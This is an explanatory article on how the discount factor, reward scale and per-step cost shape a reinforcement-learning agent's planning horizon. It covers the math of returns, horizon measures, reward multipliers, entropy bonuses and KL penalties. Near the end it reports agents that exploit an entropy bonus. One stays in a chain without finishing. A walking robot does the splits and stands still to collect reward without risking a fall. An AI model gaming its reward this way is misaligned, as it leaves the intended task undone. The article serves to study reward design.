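# Discount Factor, Reward Scale and Per-Step Cost: How Each Shapes an Agent's Planning Horizon and What That Means for Specifying Rewards

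## Rewards, returns and episodes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The designer writes a rule that assigns a number, the reward, to what happens at each step, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to make the total as large as possible. The designer needs to know how to rate solutions but not how to solve the task, as Roy (2024) points out in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis on how to write such rules.

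The discount factor, reward scale and per-step cost are easy to confuse because each seems to affect how much the future counts. The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. The reward scale, m, is a positive number that multiplies every reward in the task. The per-step cost, c, is a fixed positive amount that the designer subtracts from the reward at every step until the task ends. A designer can change any of them by editing one line of code, but they have different effects, and changing the wrong one may produce an agent that abandons a task it could have finished.

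### States, actions and policies

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Sutton and Barto describe it as a loop in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). At each time step the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. One step later the environment returns a reward and a new state. A designer specifies an MDP by listing the possible states and actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the reward for each step. "Markov" means that a state must include everything about the past that affects the future.

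A state can be a long list of sensor readings, but the reward is always a single number. In one of Sutton and Barto's examples, an office robot that collects empty soda cans gets +1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it.

The lecture notes *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021) use the example of a robot on a grid of three rows and four columns. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to either side with probability 0.1 each. Two squares are exits, with rewards of +1 and −1, and entering any other square gives a reward of −0.04. If moves never slipped, a fixed list such as "down, down, right, right, right" would be an optimal plan. With slips, the same list can leave the robot on many different squares, so the robot needs an instruction for every square where it might land. A complete set of such instructions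 is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and this is what the agent learns.

### From rewards to the return

Write r₀ for the reward that follows the agent's first action, r₁ for the next, and so on. The return of a run is their weighted sum:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … = Σ γ^t r_t

The first reward counts in full, the second at γ times its size, the third at γ² times. With γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and with γ = 1 the return is the plain total. (Sutton and Barto number each reward one higher, which changes none of the weights.)

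In an exercise from Sutton and Barto's chapter, an agent receives the rewards −1, 2, 6, 3 and 2, and then the run ends. With γ = 0.5, the return is −1 + 1 + 1.5 + 0.375 + 0.125 = 2. It would be 12 with γ = 1 and −1 with γ = 0.

The environment, and sometimes the policy, is random, so the return varies from run to run. The agent's objective is therefore the expected return, the average over all the runs a policy could produce. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onward. An optimal policy has an expected return at least as high as any other policy's from every state. A finite MDP always has at least one optimal policy and may have several.

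Reward and objective are thus different things, although both are loosely called "what the agent maximises". The reward is a number for each step, while the objective is a number for each policy and depends on γ as well as the rewards. Another of Sutton and Barto's exercises illustrates the difference. An agent repeatedly chooses between two loops, each of which returns it to its starting point in two steps. The left loop gives rewards of +1 and then 0, and the right loop gives 0 and then +2. Going left forever returns 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …, and going right forever returns 2γ times that sum. Right is therefore better when γ is above 0.5, left is better when γ is below it, and they tie at 0.5. Two designers who use these same rewards but choose γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.1 have set their agents different tasks, and the optimal policy for one is suboptimal for the other.

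Some researchers define a task as more than a list of rewards. White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, defines the environment as the states, actions and transition probabilities, and the task as a separate layer on top that includes both the reward function and the discount. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a more general definition, in which a task is an environment plus any specification that gives every policy a score.

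Economists use the discount factor to describe a person's willingness to trade present for future consumption. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) contrasts this with reinforcement learning, where users often treat γ as a setting to tune because a value below 1 keeps infinite sums finite and helps algorithms converge. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) holds that γ should ideally come from the task, but reports that a lower γ generally gives more stable performance when the agent is a neural network, even when the true objective is undiscounted. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the choice "often problem-dependent" and notes that values close to 1 are common. A designer may therefore be handling two discount factors, one that expresses the task and one that suits the learning algorithm, and it helps to know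 which one the code uses.

### Episodes and terminal states

Many tasks end, such as playing a game of chess or getting a robot out of a maze. Sutton and Barto call each run of such a task an episode and the state in which it stops the terminal state. The agent then starts a new episode. A task that goes on without limit, such as controlling a chemical plant, is a continuing task.

Discounting is most useful in continuing tasks. An agent that receives +1 at every step forever has an infinite undiscounted total, and so does an agent that receives +2, so comparing totals cannot rank them. With γ below 1, the discounted totals are finite. For a reward of +1 per step, the total is S = 1 + γ + γ² + …. Everything after the first term equals γS, so S = 1 + γS and S = 1/(1−γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. If the rewards stop after n steps, the total is (1−γ^n)/(1−γ).

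*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) describes two traditional set-ups, continuing tasks with a fixed γ below 1 and episodic tasks with γ = 1. Roy adds that practitioners often discount episodic tasks too. When every episode is sure to end, discounting is not mathematically necessary, so a γ below 1 is a choice about what the agent should prefer or how well it learns. Gao explains that discounting can also represent the chance of an episode ending, so γ = 0.9 can stand for a 10% chance at each step that the next step never comes.

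*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) argues against discounting as an objective for continuing tasks, though it does not object to the sum of rewards in episodic tasks. An optimal policy is defined as one that is best from every state. When there are too many states for a table, the agent usually cannot represent that policy, and among the policies it can represent, one may do better from some states and worse from others. Choosing between them requires a single score for each policy. The paper finds that many of the usual discounted scores fail to capture the continuing nature of the task, while others are equivalent to undiscounted ones. This problem does not arise in small examples, where a table can hold the whole policy.

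Sutton and Barto cover both kinds of task with one formula by treating the end of an episode as entry into an absorbing state, which leads only to itself and always gives zero reward. An episode with three rewards of +1 has the reward sequence +1, +1, +1, 0, 0, 0, …, and its return is the same whether the sum stops at the third step or continues forever. Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026) describe a matching convention for robot planning in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*. They give the robot a special termination action at the goal that adds no cost from then on, so the total cost of reaching a reachable goal is finite without discounting. They regard the usual discount factor as arbitrary, with little engineering meaning. White gets the same return as Sutton and Barto by setting the discount to 0 on the last transition and sending the agent straight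 back to the start.

This determines the value of leaving. After the exit, the agent receives zero reward per step, whatever it received before, so a step with a reward of −0.04 is worse than being finished and a step with a reward of +0.04 is better. A continuing task never ends, so it has no zero-reward period after an exit to compare with.

Designers can often express the same goal with different rewards. For a cart that must keep a pole upright, Sutton and Barto describe an episodic version with a reward of +1 for every step before the pole falls, so the return is the number of steps survived. In their continuing version, the reward is −1 at each fall and 0 otherwise, with γ below 1. A fall on step K then contributes −γ^(K−1) to the return, which is a smaller loss the later the fall comes. In both versions, the agent maximizes its return by keeping the pole up as long as possible.

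In their maze example, the robot gets +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discounting, and after a while it shows no improvement. This is because an escape in ten steps and an escape in ten thousand both have a return of 1. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* likewise notes that in navigation tasks, an undiscounted reward at the goal gives the agent no incentive to get there sooner. The designer can set γ below 1, which makes a late +1 worth less than an early one, or give a reward of −1 for every step until the robot is out, which Sutton and Barto describe as a frequent choice for mazes. Either change makes a quick escape score higher than a slow one.

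### An agent between two exits

A smaller version of Gao's grid is enough to test that conclusion. An agent starts in a corridor, one step from an exit with reward −1 and k steps from an exit with reward +1. The near exit can represent giving up on a job, and the far exit can represent finishing it. Moves always succeed. Entering an exit gives its reward and ends the episode, after which every reward is zero. All other steps give 0 unless the designer adds a per-step cost. The agent can also move back and forth forever without leaving.

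When k = 5, the walk to the far exit gives the rewards 0, 0, 0, 0, +1, so the return is γ⁴, or about 0.66 when γ = 0.9. The near exit gives a single, undiscounted reward of −1 on the first step.

If the designer multiplies every reward by m = 10, the far walk gives rewards of 0, 0, 0, 0, +10 and the near exit gives −10. If the designer instead keeps the original scale and adds a per-step cost of c = 0.1, the far walk gives −0.1 four times and then +1, because the step into an exit gives only the exit's reward. The far walk's return is then γ⁴ − 0.1(1 + γ + γ² + γ³), or about 0.31 when γ = 0.9. The near exit's return is still −1, because the agent's only step is the one into the exit.

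For any k, and any γ above 0 and below 1, the returns are as follows.

| Rewards | Near exit | Far exit | Never leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first written | −1 | γ^(k−1) | 0 |
| All multiplied by m | −m | mγ^(k−1) | 0 |
| With a per-step cost c | −1 | γ^(k−1) − c(1−γ^(k−1))/(1−γ) | −c/(1−γ) |

With γ = 1, the far exit's return under a per-step cost is 1 − c(k−1), and the return from pacing forever falls without limit. Using the cost and the multiplier together multiplies the whole bottom row by m.

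The multiplier and the per-step cost c change the rewards themselves, while the discount factor γ changes only how they add up to a return. A lower γ, a multiplier below 1 and a higher c all reduce the return of the walk to the far exit. But the agent's choice depends on how the entries in a row compare with one another, so a lower return for that walk does not by itself determine what the agent will do. Which of the three numbers determines how far ahead the agent looks, and what do the other two affect?

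## How the discount factor sets the planning horizon

The discount factor, γ, determines how far ahead the agent looks. A reward t steps away is weighted by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for 35% of its face value, and one a hundred steps away counts for less than 0.003%. With γ = 0.99, the same rewards count for 90% and 37%. The weights shrink smoothly and never reach zero, so researchers use several conventions for where the horizon ends.

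### Three measures of the horizon

The usual measure of the planning horizon is the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ). This is the sum of all the discount weights, so +1 per step forever is worth as much as 1/(1−γ) undiscounted steps of +1. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) uses it to space the discount factors in its experiments. These run from γ = 0.5 to γ = 0.998, with effective horizons of 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512 steps, plus an undiscounted case.

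The half-life is the delay at which a reward's weight falls to one half. Solving γ^h = 0.5 gives h = ln 0.5/ln γ.

The ε-horizon is the number of steps after which only a small fraction ε of the total discount weight remains (Leike, 2016, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, in a chapter based mostly on earlier work by Marcus Hutter and Tor Lattimore). The weights from step k onward add up to γ^k/(1−γ), which is a fraction γ^k of the total, so the ε-horizon is the smallest whole number k for which γ^k ≤ ε, or log_γ ε rounded up.

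| γ | Effective horizon, 1/(1−γ) | Half-life | 1% horizon, before rounding up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 43.7 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69.0 | 458.2 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 692.8 | 4,602.9 |

The 1% horizon is more than six times the half-life, so saying that an agent "plans 100 steps ahead" means little unless the speaker specifies the measure. When γ is close to 1, the effective horizon of 1/(1−γ) steps covers only about 63% of the total weight.

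For γ close to 1, ln(1/γ) is nearly equal to 1−γ. The half-life is then about 0.69 times the effective horizon, the 1% horizon is about 4.6 times the effective horizon, and all three grow about tenfold when 1−γ is divided by ten. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 is a small numerical change, but it lengthens the effective horizon tenfold, the same factor as raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99.

With a fixed γ, the horizon is the same at every point in the agent's life. Leike compares this with other ways of weighting the future. If the agent weights all steps equally up to a fixed final step, its horizon shrinks as that step approaches. If step t has weight 1/t², the horizon grows as the agent ages, and at step 10 its 1% horizon is about 990 steps.

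None of these formulas includes the reward, so changing the rewards while keeping γ fixed does not change the effective horizon, half-life or ε-horizon.

### Discounting as a chance of stopping

Gao remarks that γ = 0.9 can stand for a 10% chance of the episode ending. To see why, suppose an agent does not discount, but after each step its run stops with probability 1−γ and it gets no further reward. It collects a reward t steps away only if the run lasts that long, which has probability γ^t, so its expected total is Σ γ^t r_t. This is also the discounted return of an agent whose run never stops in this way, so both agents rank all policies in the same order.

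The three measures then describe how long runs last. With a 1% chance of stopping after each step, the average run lasts 100 steps, half end within about 69, and roughly one in a hundred lasts more than 458.

This interpretation assumes that the chance of stopping at each step (the hazard) is known, constant and beyond the agent's control, and that a stopped run is worth exactly zero from then on. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026), which compares waiting decisions in biology, economics and machine learning, covers the case where the hazard is uncertain. Averaging over many possible hazards gives a discount rate that falls with delay. In the simplest version, a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1 + ht), where h is the average hazard. No single value of γ can reproduce these weights. With h = 0.01, a reward 458 steps away keeps 18% of its value, compared with 1% under a known, constant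 hazard, because a run that has lasted 458 steps probably has a low hazard.

### How much delay a larger reward can offset

Although rewards do not appear in the horizon formulas, they do affect which option the agent picks. Suppose an agent can have a reward r now or a larger reward R after k steps, and both are positive. Waiting is better when γ^k R > r. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives:

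k < ln(R/r) / ln(1/γ)

The right-hand side is the longest delay that the larger reward can offset.

| R/r | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.6 steps | 69 steps | 693 steps |
| 10 | 22 steps | 229 steps | 2,301 steps |
| 100 | 44 steps | 458 steps | 4,603 steps |
| 1,000,000 | 131 steps | 1,375 steps | 13,809 steps |

The rows for 2 and 100 repeat the half-life and the 1% horizon, since a reward whose weight has fallen to 1% must be 100 times as large to match an immediate one. Each tenfold increase in R adds about 22 steps at γ = 0.9 and 229 at γ = 0.99. This qualifies the claim that the horizon is independent of reward size, because the time the agent will wait for the larger of two rewards grows with the logarithm of their ratio. Changing γ has a much stronger effect. At γ = 0.999 the agent will wait 2,301 steps for a tenfold reward. To get the same wait at γ =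 0.99, the designer would have to make the later reward about 11 billion times as large as the immediate one. Multiplying both rewards by the same number doesn't change R/r, so it doesn't change the longest acceptable delay.

The corridor from the previous section illustrates this if its near exit pays +0.1 instead of −1, a tenth of the far exit's +1. With γ = 0.9, the agent walks to the far exit if it is at most 22 steps away, since a reward earned on the 22nd step is discounted only 21 times. With γ = 0.99, it will walk up to 230 steps. In the original corridor, where the near exit pays −1, the agent walks to the far exit at any distance, because a discounted +1 is always above zero.

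Tannira and Bettencourt give a more general rule that also covers rewards that grow while the agent waits. The agent should wait as long as the reward's growth rate exceeds the discount rate, which is −ln γ per step for a fixed γ. Suppose a reward grows from zero by the same amount at every step and the agent can collect it once. Its growth rate after τ steps is 1/τ, so the best time to collect is τ = 1/ln(1/γ). At γ = 0.99 this is 99.5 steps, almost exactly the effective horizon. The amount added per step cancels out, so an agent whose reward grows by 1,000 per step waits just as long as one whose reward grows by 1.

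Delay reduces a reward's value much more under discounting than it does for an agent that maximises its average reward per step. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, a thesis on demonstration software for reinforcement-learning agents, describes a chain of states in which the agent can take small rewards or work towards a large one that arrives every N steps. For an agent that maximises average reward, the large reward is the better choice when N is below the ratio of the large reward to the small one. If the agent instead discounts at γ = 0.99 and could otherwise have the small reward at every step, the longest worthwhile cycle falls from 1,000 steps to 239 for a ratio of 1,000, and from 10,000 steps to 460 for a ratio of 10,000.

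Discounting makes an agent prefer to postpone losses, the opposite of its effect on rewards. At γ = 0.99, an agent would rather lose 90 in 458 steps than lose 1 now, because the later loss has a discounted size of only about 0.9. Tannira and Bettencourt point out that if a loss always grows more slowly than discounting shrinks it, the agent puts it off forever, and they compare this with runaway personal or national debt. A designer who lowers γ to make an agent act promptly may therefore also make it more willing to leave large losses for later.

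### What lies beyond the horizon

A limit on the size of individual rewards also limits how much the distant future can matter. Suppose that no reward is larger than R_max, in either direction. The rewards from step H onward then contribute at most

R_max (γ^H + γ^(H+1) + γ^(H+2) + …) = γ^H R_max / (1−γ)

to the return. With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, everything after the first 458 steps adds up to about 1 at most, out of a largest possible return of 100. Everything after the first 917 steps adds less than 0.01.

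Leike proves a version of this bound for general discounting schemes, with rewards between 0 and 1. He divides the return by the total weight, so for a fixed γ his bound is γ^H. As a consequence, he states that if two policies act identically for H steps, their values differ by at most this bound. A planning algorithm can use the result to decide when to stop searching. With rewards between 0 and R_max, a plan that leads another by more than γ^H R_max/(1−γ) after H steps will stay ahead whatever comes later. If rewards can also be negative, the lead has to be twice as large.

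When the lead is smaller than that, rewards beyond the horizon can still determine the optimal policy. If the far exit in the original corridor is 5,001 steps away and γ = 0.99, walking there is worth 0.99^5000, or about 1.5 × 10⁻²², while pacing forever is worth 0 and taking the near exit is worth −1. Walking to the far exit is still optimal, although it is more than ten times as far away as the 1% horizon. The horizon measures how much distant rewards weigh against nearer ones, and in this corridor no nearer reward outweighs the distant one. A learning algorithm that estimates values from noisy experience would have little chance of detecting a difference this small, which is one reason designers also consider ease of learning when they choose γ.

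If rewards have no upper limit, there is no R_max to put into the formula. For any H, some reward beyond step H could be large enough to reverse the agent's choice. Suppose an agent holds an investment that grows by 2% per step and can be cashed in once, at any time. With γ = 0.99, each step of waiting multiplies the discounted payoff by 1.02 × 0.99 = 1.0098, so waiting one more step is always better. But an agent that waits forever gets nothing, so no policy is optimal. Tannira and Bettencourt list the same limiting case, in which growth always outpaces discounting and the agent never acts. If the investment instead paid out its current value at every step, the return would be infinite.

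Unbounded rewards cause this problem when they keep growing by a factor of more than 1/γ per step, which is about 1.01 for γ = 0.99. A reward that grows by a fixed amount per step also eventually exceeds any limit, but its percentage growth per step falls below the discount rate, so the agent collects it after about 1/(1−γ) steps. Leike avoids the problem by assuming that rewards are bounded, and notes that defining an optimal action is no longer straightforward without this assumption.

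### Policies that switch as γ rises

Raising γ steadily increases the weight an agent gives to later rewards, and it can also change which choice is best. Samiei and colleagues give two small decision problems where this happens. In both, the agent stands at a fork, and going left earns 10 immediately.

In the "trap-jackpot fork", the right branch leads to a distant jackpot. The paper's reported values for this branch fit 200γ⁴, the discounted value of a reward of 200 delayed by four steps. The paper gives γ = 0.5 as the point where the agent switches from left to right, but the right branch is already worth more there, at 12.5 against 10 for the left. The two branches tie when γ⁴ = 10/200, or γ ≈ 0.473. The effective horizon is then only 1.9 steps, but the agent will wait four steps because the jackpot is twenty times as large as the immediate reward.

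In the "hazard fork", the right branch gives rewards of 0, then +50, then −50, for a return of 50γ − 50γ². It beats the left branch when γ − γ² > 0.2, which is true for γ between about 0.276 and 0.724.

| γ | Left | Right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 8 | Left |
| 0.3 | 10 | 10.5 | Right |
| 0.5 | 10 | 12.5 | Right |
| 0.7 | 10 | 10.5 | Right |
| 0.8 | 10 | 8 | Left |

The policy switches twice as γ increases. At γ = 0.2, the +50 is discounted too heavily to outweigh an immediate 10, so the agent goes left. At γ = 0.5, the agent values the +50 at 25 and the −50 that follows at only −12.5, so it goes right. At γ = 0.8, the loss cancels most of the gain, and the agent goes left again. The most short-sighted and the most far-sighted agents both go left, for different reasons, so an observer cannot work out an agent's horizon from this choice alone. A moderate increase in γ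 can also make behaviour worse by the designer's own standard. If the designer cares about the undiscounted total, left is the better choice, and raising γ from 0.2 to 0.5 leads the agent into the hazard.

The reward sequences limit how often such switches can happen. Subtracting one branch's return from the other's gives a polynomial in γ, and by Descartes' rule of signs it has no more positive roots than its coefficients have sign changes. The hazard fork's polynomial, −10 + 50γ − 50γ², has two sign changes, and there are two switches. The jackpot's polynomial, −10 + 200γ⁴, has one sign change, and there is one switch. Multiple switches therefore require gains and losses that alternate over time, as when an action is beneficial at first and causes damage later.

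A longer horizon also makes it worth giving up immediate reward to gain information. Tannira and Bettencourt describe an agent with two slot machines. The safe machine pays a fixed amount between 0 and 1 on every pull. The risky one pays either 1 every time or 0 every time, and a single pull reveals which. If the risky machine is good with probability ψ, the agent should try it whenever the safe payment is below ψ/(1 − γ + γψ). With ψ = 0.1 and γ = 0, the agent compares only immediate payoffs and tries the risky machine if the safe one pays less than 0.1. With γ = 0.9 the threshold is 0.53, and with γ = 0.99 it is 0.92. At γ = 0.99, the agent gives up a safe payment of 0.9 for a 10% chance of 1 because, if the risky machine is good, it can collect the extra 0.1 on every later pull.

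Samiei and colleagues also tested how the best discount factor depends on where rewards lie. Their agents had to collect 40 rewards, each worth 1, from two clusters in a 25-by-25 grid. The researchers trained agents with ten discount factors and compared the total rewards they collected after about 9,900 episodes, averaged over ten runs. The best γ was 0.938 when the clusters were compact, an effective horizon of about 16 steps, and 0.969 when the rewards were more scattered, or about 32 steps. Larger discount factors also did better when each cluster held fewer rewards. Since every reward had the same size, the differences came from spacing. However, the results do not isolate the effect of γ on the optimal policy, because γ also affects how well an algorithm learns.

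### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play the video game Dota 2, is a well-documented case of a team lengthening an agent's horizon during training. In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that a game lasts about 45 minutes and that the system acts every 0.133 seconds, which makes roughly 20,000 steps. They convert the effective horizon into playing time by multiplying it by the length of a step, T:

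H = T / (1−γ)

The sources give two sets of values for γ. In a post about the project, OpenAI describes raising it from 0.998 to 0.9997 (half-lives of 46 seconds and five minutes) during what was then the latest training run. For the run that produced the agent that beat the world champions in April 2019, Berner and colleagues list an increase in the horizon from 60 to 840 seconds, which corresponds to raising γ from about 0.9978 to 0.99984. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five (2019)* gives a matching final value of 1 − 1/6300.

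| Setting | γ | Effective horizon | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's post, before | 0.998 | 67 seconds | 46 seconds |
| OpenAI's post, after | 0.9997 | 7.4 minutes | 5.1 minutes |
| Berner and colleagues, lowest | 0.9978 | 60 seconds | 42 seconds |
| Berner and colleagues, highest | 0.99984 | 14 minutes | 9.7 minutes |

These conversions hold only for steps of 0.133 seconds, and the same γ would cover half as much playing time if the agent acted twice as often. The change greatly affected what the agent could take into account at the start of a game. At the first step of a 20,000-step game, a reward at the end has a weight of about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ with a 60-second horizon and about 4% with an 840-second horizon.

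Berner and colleagues measured how the horizon affects play by taking an agent trained with a 180-second horizon and continuing its training with several different horizons. They started from a skilled agent because they did not expect one trained from scratch to plan far ahead. Longer horizons gave higher win rates against the original agent, up to the longest they tried (6 to 12 minutes), but with diminishing gains. This experiment is better evidence than the main run, in which the team also changed many other settings.

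The final increase in horizon may have contributed little. The team later trained a second agent, Rerun, whose horizon increased from 180 to 360 seconds. Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five before the planned increase to 840 seconds took place, and Berner and colleagues conclude that going beyond 360 seconds was not important.

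## What multiplying all rewards changes

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number m leaves the best behaviour unchanged. To see this, write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π under the original rewards, and J_m(π) for its expected return after the multiplication:

J_m(π) = E[Σ γ^t · m r_t] = m · E[Σ γ^t r_t] = m J(π)

If J(π) > J(π′), then m J(π) > m J(π′), because m is positive.

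Every policy's return changes by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. In the corridor with k = 5 and γ = 0.9, setting m = 10 changes the return from 0.66 to 6.6 for the far exit and from −1 to −10 for the near exit, while the return for pacing forever stays at 0. The proof covers the whole ranking, not just the best policy, so it also applies to an agent whose neural network can represent only some policies.

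Multiplying every reward by m multiplies the discounted sum by m and leaves the discount weights γ^t unchanged, so no choice of m makes an agent more or less far-sighted.

The proof has three premises: the multiplier applies to every reward, the agent maximises an expected sum of rewards, and the objective contains nothing else. Training a language model can satisfy all three. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), sets out the usual formulation, in which each token (a word or piece of a word) is one action, the reward is zero until the answer is complete, and γ is commonly 1. If training maximises only the expected final score, marking answers out of 100 instead of out of 1 does not change which model is best. But many real set-ups break at least one premise.

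### Scaling only some of the rewards

A designer who wants an agent to pursue the goal more strongly may multiply only the goal's reward. This changes the ratios between rewards, and therefore the task. Sutton and Barto's can-collecting robot gets +1 per can and −3 per rescue, so a rescue cancels out three cans. If the designer raises only the reward for cans to +10, a rescue cancels out less than a third of a can, which favors taking more risks with the robot's battery.

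Raising one reward alone can look like lengthening the agent's horizon. In the corridor whose near exit gives +0.1, an agent with γ = 0.9 will walk up to 22 steps for a far reward of +1 and up to 44 steps for a far reward of +10. The discount weights are unchanged, and the agent walks further only because the far reward is now 100 times the near one.

The same applies when a task has a per-step cost. Multiplying the exit rewards by 10 while leaving the cost at 0.1 gives the same ranking of policies as keeping the original exit rewards and cutting the cost to 0.01.

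### Clipping and attitudes to risk

Some designers clip rewards, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) likens rescaling to the clipping common in Atari games, since both compress the range of returns that a network must estimate. But clipping can change the optimal policy. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 can have a reward of 1 now or 10 after five steps. The later reward is worth 5.9, so the agent waits. If the designer clips rewards at 1, the later reward is worth only 0.59 and the agent takes the immediate one. An observer might conclude that the agent had become short-sighted, although γ is still 0.9.

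The reward scale matters when rewards are clipped. If the designer multiplies both rewards by 0.1 before clipping, they become 0.1 and 1, so the limit has no effect and the agent again waits for the larger reward.

Scale can also matter when the agent maximises something other than the average return. For example, an agent that maximises the expected value of 1 − e^(−G), where G is the return, is averse to risk because each extra unit of return adds less than the one before. If it must choose between a certain return of 1 and an even chance of 0 or 3, it scores the certain option at 0.63 and the gamble at 0.48, so it takes the certain option. After all rewards are multiplied by 0.1, the scores are 0.095 and 0.130, so it gambles. An agent that maximises the expected return would gamble in both cases, since the gamble's average is higher. Not every risk-sensitive objective behaves this way.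 The average return over the worst tenth of runs, for example, is multiplied by m, so the ranking of options stays the same.

### Entropy bonuses and KL penalties

Many algorithms add a regulariser, an extra term that keeps the policy from becoming too predictable or changing too much. One common choice is an entropy bonus. Entropy, H, measures how random the agent's choice of action is, and a weight α, called the temperature, sets how much randomness is worth. If the designer multiplies the rewards by m but not the bonus, the objective becomes

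E[Σ γ^t (m r_t + αH_t)] = m · E[Σ γ^t (r_t + (α/m)H_t)]

The factor in front does not affect the ranking, so multiplying the rewards by m is the same as dividing the temperature by m.

This became a practical problem in soft actor-critic, an algorithm for controlling simulated robots. In *Soft Actor-Critic*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) leave α out of most of their equations because multiplying the rewards by 1/α has the same effect. They then had to tune the reward scale for each task, and report that it was the only setting that needed tuning. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, small rewards produced an almost uniformly random policy that failed to exploit the reward. With large rewards, the robot learned quickly at first, but its policy soon became nearly deterministic and settled on poor behaviour because it explored too little.

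The right scale varies widely between tasks. *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that the simulated Minitaur, another four-legged robot, needed rewards roughly a hundred times larger than the benchmark tasks did. Its remedy is to set a target entropy and let the algorithm adjust α to reach it. If the rewards grow tenfold, the α that meets the target also grows tenfold, and the optimal policy stays the same. Scale can still matter early in training, before α has adjusted.

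For language models, the usual regulariser is a KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities for different answers have drifted from those of a reference model, typically the model before reinforcement learning. Training maximises the expected reward minus β times this divergence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the exact solution. For a prompt x, the best model gives an answer y a probability proportional to

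π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The reward r and penalty weight β appear only as the ratio r/β, so multiplying the rewards by m again has the same effect as dividing β by m. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) likewise reduces a reward scale a and a KL coefficient λ to the single ratio λ/a.

Two small examples show how strong the effect is. In the first, an agent with an entropy bonus (α = 1) chooses once between two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0. In the second, a language model with a KL penalty (β = 1) gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and its reference model is correct 10% of the time.

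| Reward multiplier m | Better action, with entropy bonus | Correct answer, with KL penalty | Either case, no regulariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 10.9% | 100% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 23.2% | 100% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.96% | 100% |

The last column is the standard setting, where scale has no effect. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that setting β to 0 in language-model training removes any reference to the original model from the objective, so training can destroy abilities the model already had.

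Training in rounds can have the same effect as larger rewards if each round uses the previous round's model as its new reference. Every round multiplies the probabilities by another factor of exp(r/β), so n rounds give exp(nr/β), the same as one round with rewards n times as large. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* uses this equivalence to assign round n a penalty scale of β/n relative to the original model. A team can therefore weaken the original model's influence by updating the reference, without changing the reward function.

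Penalty weights can't always be compared directly between papers, because some papers put the weight on the reward instead. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) maximises β times the reward minus the divergence, so a higher β allows more drift. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) writes the objective both ways and shows that they differ only by a constant factor. The convention also matters when a designer divides rewards by their standard deviation, σ. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as changing the temperature from α to α/σ, which is correct if α multiplies the reward. If α multiplies the KL term instead, dividing the rewards by σ is equivalent to keeping the original rewards and changing the KL weight to ασ.

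### When a regulariser changes the length of an episode

A regulariser summed over steps is a reward or cost at each step. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022) show in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* that an entropy bonus can stop an agent from finishing its task. Their simplest example is a chain of five positions. The agent starts at the left end and gets −0.05 per step until it reaches the right end, where the episode stops. With an entropy weight of α = 0.2, a fully random policy earns an entropy bonus of about 0.14 per step. This makes the net reward about +0.09 per step, so staying in the chain is better than leaving.

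Across nine random seeds, soft actor-critic made almost no progress on this task with α fixed at 0.2. With an adjustable α, it eventually succeeded on every seed but learned more slowly than two modified versions. One left the entropy reward out of its value estimates, and the other shifted the entropy reward so that it averaged zero.

In this example, the reward scale affects whether the agent finishes. Multiplying the task rewards by 3 would raise the per-step cost to 0.15, slightly more than a random policy's bonus, so the agent would no longer gain by staying. Yu and colleagues likewise stress that the relative sizes of these numbers matter, not their absolute values.

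A two-legged walking robot behaved similarly. It could earn 300 for reaching a distant destination and lost 100 if it fell. After about a million training steps, it began doing the splits and staying still, which let it collect entropy rewards without risking a fall. Most episodes ran to the 1,600-step limit. The robot was still struggling at two million training steps, even though the entropy bonus had become very small by then.

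When the chain had no end, so the task continued forever, all three versions learned equally well. In a task that never ends, adding the same amount to every reward does not change which policy is best. The three versions also had very similar learning curves on several standard locomotion tasks that do have endings.

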